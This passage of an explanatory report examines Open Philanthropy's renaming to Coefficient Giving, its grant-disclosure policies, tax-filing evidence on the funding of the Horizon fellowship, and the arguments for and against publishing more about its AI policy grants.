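Open Philanthropy announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), the same month as Sacks's attack. It said it changed its name because it was working with more donors, and it turned its existing programmes into funds that other philanthropists could join. The attack is very unlikely to have prompted this, because choosing a name, reorganising programmes and getting a supporting quote from Bill Gates would take more than a couple of weeks.

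The funder may have wanted for some time to drop its old name, which had appeared in two years of hostile articles. But it has made little effort to hide the connection. Its older posts are still on the new site, with a note at the top giving the former name. The explanation about donors also fits the fact that outside giving had more than doubled that year.

Berger has been franker about effective altruism. In the September 2026 interview, he told Smith that the label "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point" and had taken "a lot of reputational hits", but that using reason and evidence to help others was still central to the funder's work. He said many staff, including a vaccine developer, came from outside the movement. The funder has distanced itself from the label, but Berger said it still paid for much of the movement's infrastructure.

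He did not say which hits he meant. One must be the fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been among the movement's biggest donors. The AI industry's attacks probably contributed, and the need to attract donors who care about vaccines or lead poisoning but have no interest in joining a movement might have too. The Pentagon's post against effective altruism came about two weeks after the interview, so it was not a cause.

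### What the funder publishes about its grants

Open Philanthropy made its biggest reduction in published reasoning long before the press took an interest. For its first few years it wrote in depth about most of its grants, and it explained the exceptions in *Why we don’t write in detail about every grant*. Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that detailed write-ups would no longer be the default.

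Karnofsky's reasons were partly practical. Two blog posts on why AI was a good cause for philanthropy had taken more than 70 hours of his time and only outlined the argument. Members of the public rarely sent useful criticism, so he relied on specialists for that. He also thought disclosure carried risks in policy work, because opponents could use a grantee's plans to anticipate its actions and might harass the people involved. He named AI as a subject on which some would see the funder as alarmist and others as obsessed with technology. He began to avoid the word "transparency" because it suggested that the funder would explain everything.

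For the next nine years, most grants still had a page with a short summary, but the amount of detail varied a lot. The summary for the $6 million RAND gift named the centre that received it and the staff member who had recommended it, Trevor Levin. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* gave only the total of two grants, $1,167,513, and their purpose, which was to support the recipient's "work on AI policy". A reader could not tell from this which policies the money would promote or why the funder thought the group was worth backing.

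In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individuals who received grants and removed some names from older pages. Its *Our process for publishing grant pages* gives the year but not the month or a reason, so the change may have come before Politico's article. The missing names make some later accusations hard to check. For instance, Goertzel could not find a public record of the scholarship that Jacob Coxon had supposedly received, and the removal of names is one possible explanation.

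The summaries ended in mid-2025. Under the current policy, described in Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each fund has a database with the "vast majority" of its grants. A new grant usually appears within a few months, unless the grantee wants to announce it first. TNW found one such entry for Redwood Research, which lists the amount ($36,566,000) and the research topics but not the reason the funder chose Redwood over another laboratory.

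The funder has not explained why it stopped writing summaries. Its staff were making more grants and trying to make them faster, which might explain the change, but this is a guess. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* still tells grantees that the funder's website will broadly outline its "rationale" for each grant by default. This is inconsistent with the new policy, but the text may be out of date.

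The new policy is in one way an improvement, because the old one gave no timetable and warned of backlogs. A delay of a few months is short compared with the delay in tax records, since the most recent grants Grantable lists for Horizon are still from 2024. But the grants are now spread over several databases. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* had to combine the Navigating Transformative AI Fund with another fund for global catastrophic risks to get its total. A user of *EA Grants Database*, an outside website that tracks grants, noticed that it listed nothing from Coefficient Giving since September, even though a fund's own page showed newer grants. The site's developers soon fixed this.

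The funder does not disclose some grants. Its old policy allowed it to keep a grant private if the recipient asked for privacy or might be in danger, or if the recipient worked on "contentious political issues" and publicity would help its opponents prepare. The current policy has much the same exceptions and describes such cases as rare. But AI regulation became far more contentious after 2023, so the funder could be keeping more AI policy grants private under these exceptions.

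No public count of the missing grants exists. The outside estimate for 2025 used only published entries and still exceeded the funder's narrower figure, so there is no sign of enormous gaps in AI giving as a whole. The comparison is weaker evidence about policy grants, because the exception for political work applies mainly to them and the funder's figure may exclude them.

### Tracing the 2022 Horizon grant

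Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* gives outsiders an unusually detailed record of the money that the funder set aside for Horizon's first fellows. It lists a date of January 2022, an exact sum of $2,869,940, and the names of 15 fellows with their hosts. Five fellows went to government offices, two of them in the Senate. The other ten went to think tanks and nonprofits such as Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment.

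Horizon does not appear in the record. The money went to the fellows, some of their hosts and other programme costs. An even split would be about $191,000 per fellow, but the actual division is not public, so readers cannot work out how much paid for the two people in the Senate.

Horizon spent only $222,005 in 2022, according to tax filing data on Grantable, far too little to pay 15 full-time fellows. It therefore received little or none of the $2,869,940 grant usually associated with its beginnings. This is why a search of the filings finds no such payment to Horizon, and the missing payment isn't a sign of concealment.

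The same filings reveal much larger payments to Horizon itself.

| Source of the money | Year | Amount | Purpose in the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | 2023 | $11,837,990 | General support |
| National Philanthropic Trust | 2024 | $7,527,232 | Health |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 2022 | $6,451,344 | Education |
| Vanguard Charitable | 2024 | $3,398,603 | Recipient's exempt purpose |
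| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | 2022 | $100,000 | Project support |
| Six others | 2023–2024 | $759,741 | Various |

Horizon's 2022 revenue was $11,937,990, exactly the sum of the payments from Good Ventures and the Action Fund. Horizon evidently recorded the Good Ventures grant in 2022, when it was promised, and Good Ventures reported it in 2023. The commitment therefore came before Politico's article, so the grant is not evidence of whether Good Ventures continued to support Horizon afterwards.

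The $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation cannot be part of Horizon's 2022 revenue if the other two payments account for all of that revenue, and it exceeds the $3.9 million in contributions that Cause IQ lists for 2023. Horizon may have recorded it in another year, but the filings do not confirm this.

Coefficient Giving has donor-advised funds at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust, so it may well have recommended their payments to Horizon, though both also manage money for other people. Good Ventures and the Action Fund certainly supplied 40 percent of the $30.1 million that Grantable lists for 2022 to 2024. If Coefficient Giving also recommended the payments from the two sponsors, its share was 86 percent, and Horizon depended almost entirely on a single funder rather than having several important donors.

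Donor-advised funds can benefit grantees for a reason unrelated to avoiding publicity. A public charity usually has to show that its financial support is broad enough. Coefficient Giving explains in its guidance for grantees that money from its accounts at the two sponsors counts as public support, whereas money from Good Ventures or the Action Fund does not.

Horizon's description of its finances, as reported by fundsforNGOs, a directory of funders, says it relies on foundations and individual donors and accepts no government or corporate money. This distinguishes it from fellowships that AI companies help to pay for. The description does not give the largest donor's share, which Zwetsloot had also declined to provide in 2023.

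### How much the funder should disclose

The case for privacy is strongest for individuals. A student who accepts a scholarship does not expect it to come up in a national argument years later, as Coxon's did. Some grantees also live in countries whose governments persecute people who run charitable projects, and American readers' curiosity does not justify putting them at risk.

Explaining grants publicly also takes staff time. At ten hours for each of the 226 AI grants in the 2025 count, it would take 2,260 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a year. Coefficient Giving considers lack of staff time the main limit on its growth, so it would have to do less grantmaking to publish more. Grantmakers already submit a detailed written case to senior staff before approval, but these documents may contain blunt opinions of a grantee or information given in confidence, so someone would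 have to edit them before publication.

The argument that disclosure helps opponents prepare is weaker for legislation. A law on AI binds people who disagree with the funder, and they ought to have a chance to prepare for a public debate about it. Defenders of secrecy can reply that the other side also hides its donors, as Leading the Future did when it moved money through new Delaware corporations. If only one side discloses, its opponents gain an advantage. But a philanthropy that asks for trust because it has no commercial interest in the outcome has more to lose from secrecy than a super PAC does.

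Secrecy also leads people to guess. Habryka had to piece together the funder's attitude to conservative groups from rumours, and he got part of it wrong. The funder lets grantees decide whether to acknowledge its money in their research, so a congressional aide may read a policy paper without learning who paid for it. RAND names the funders of its published research, which is a better practice, and Coefficient Giving could make this a condition of its policy grants.

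The funder could partly remedy the gaps in its disclosure with little effort and without exposing anyone. It could publish, once a year, the number and total value of the AI policy grants it has withheld from publication, and it could name the legal entity that paid each published grant. With that information, a reader could have matched the payments to Horizon in an afternoon and would know whether the funder's share was closer to 40 percent or 86 percent.
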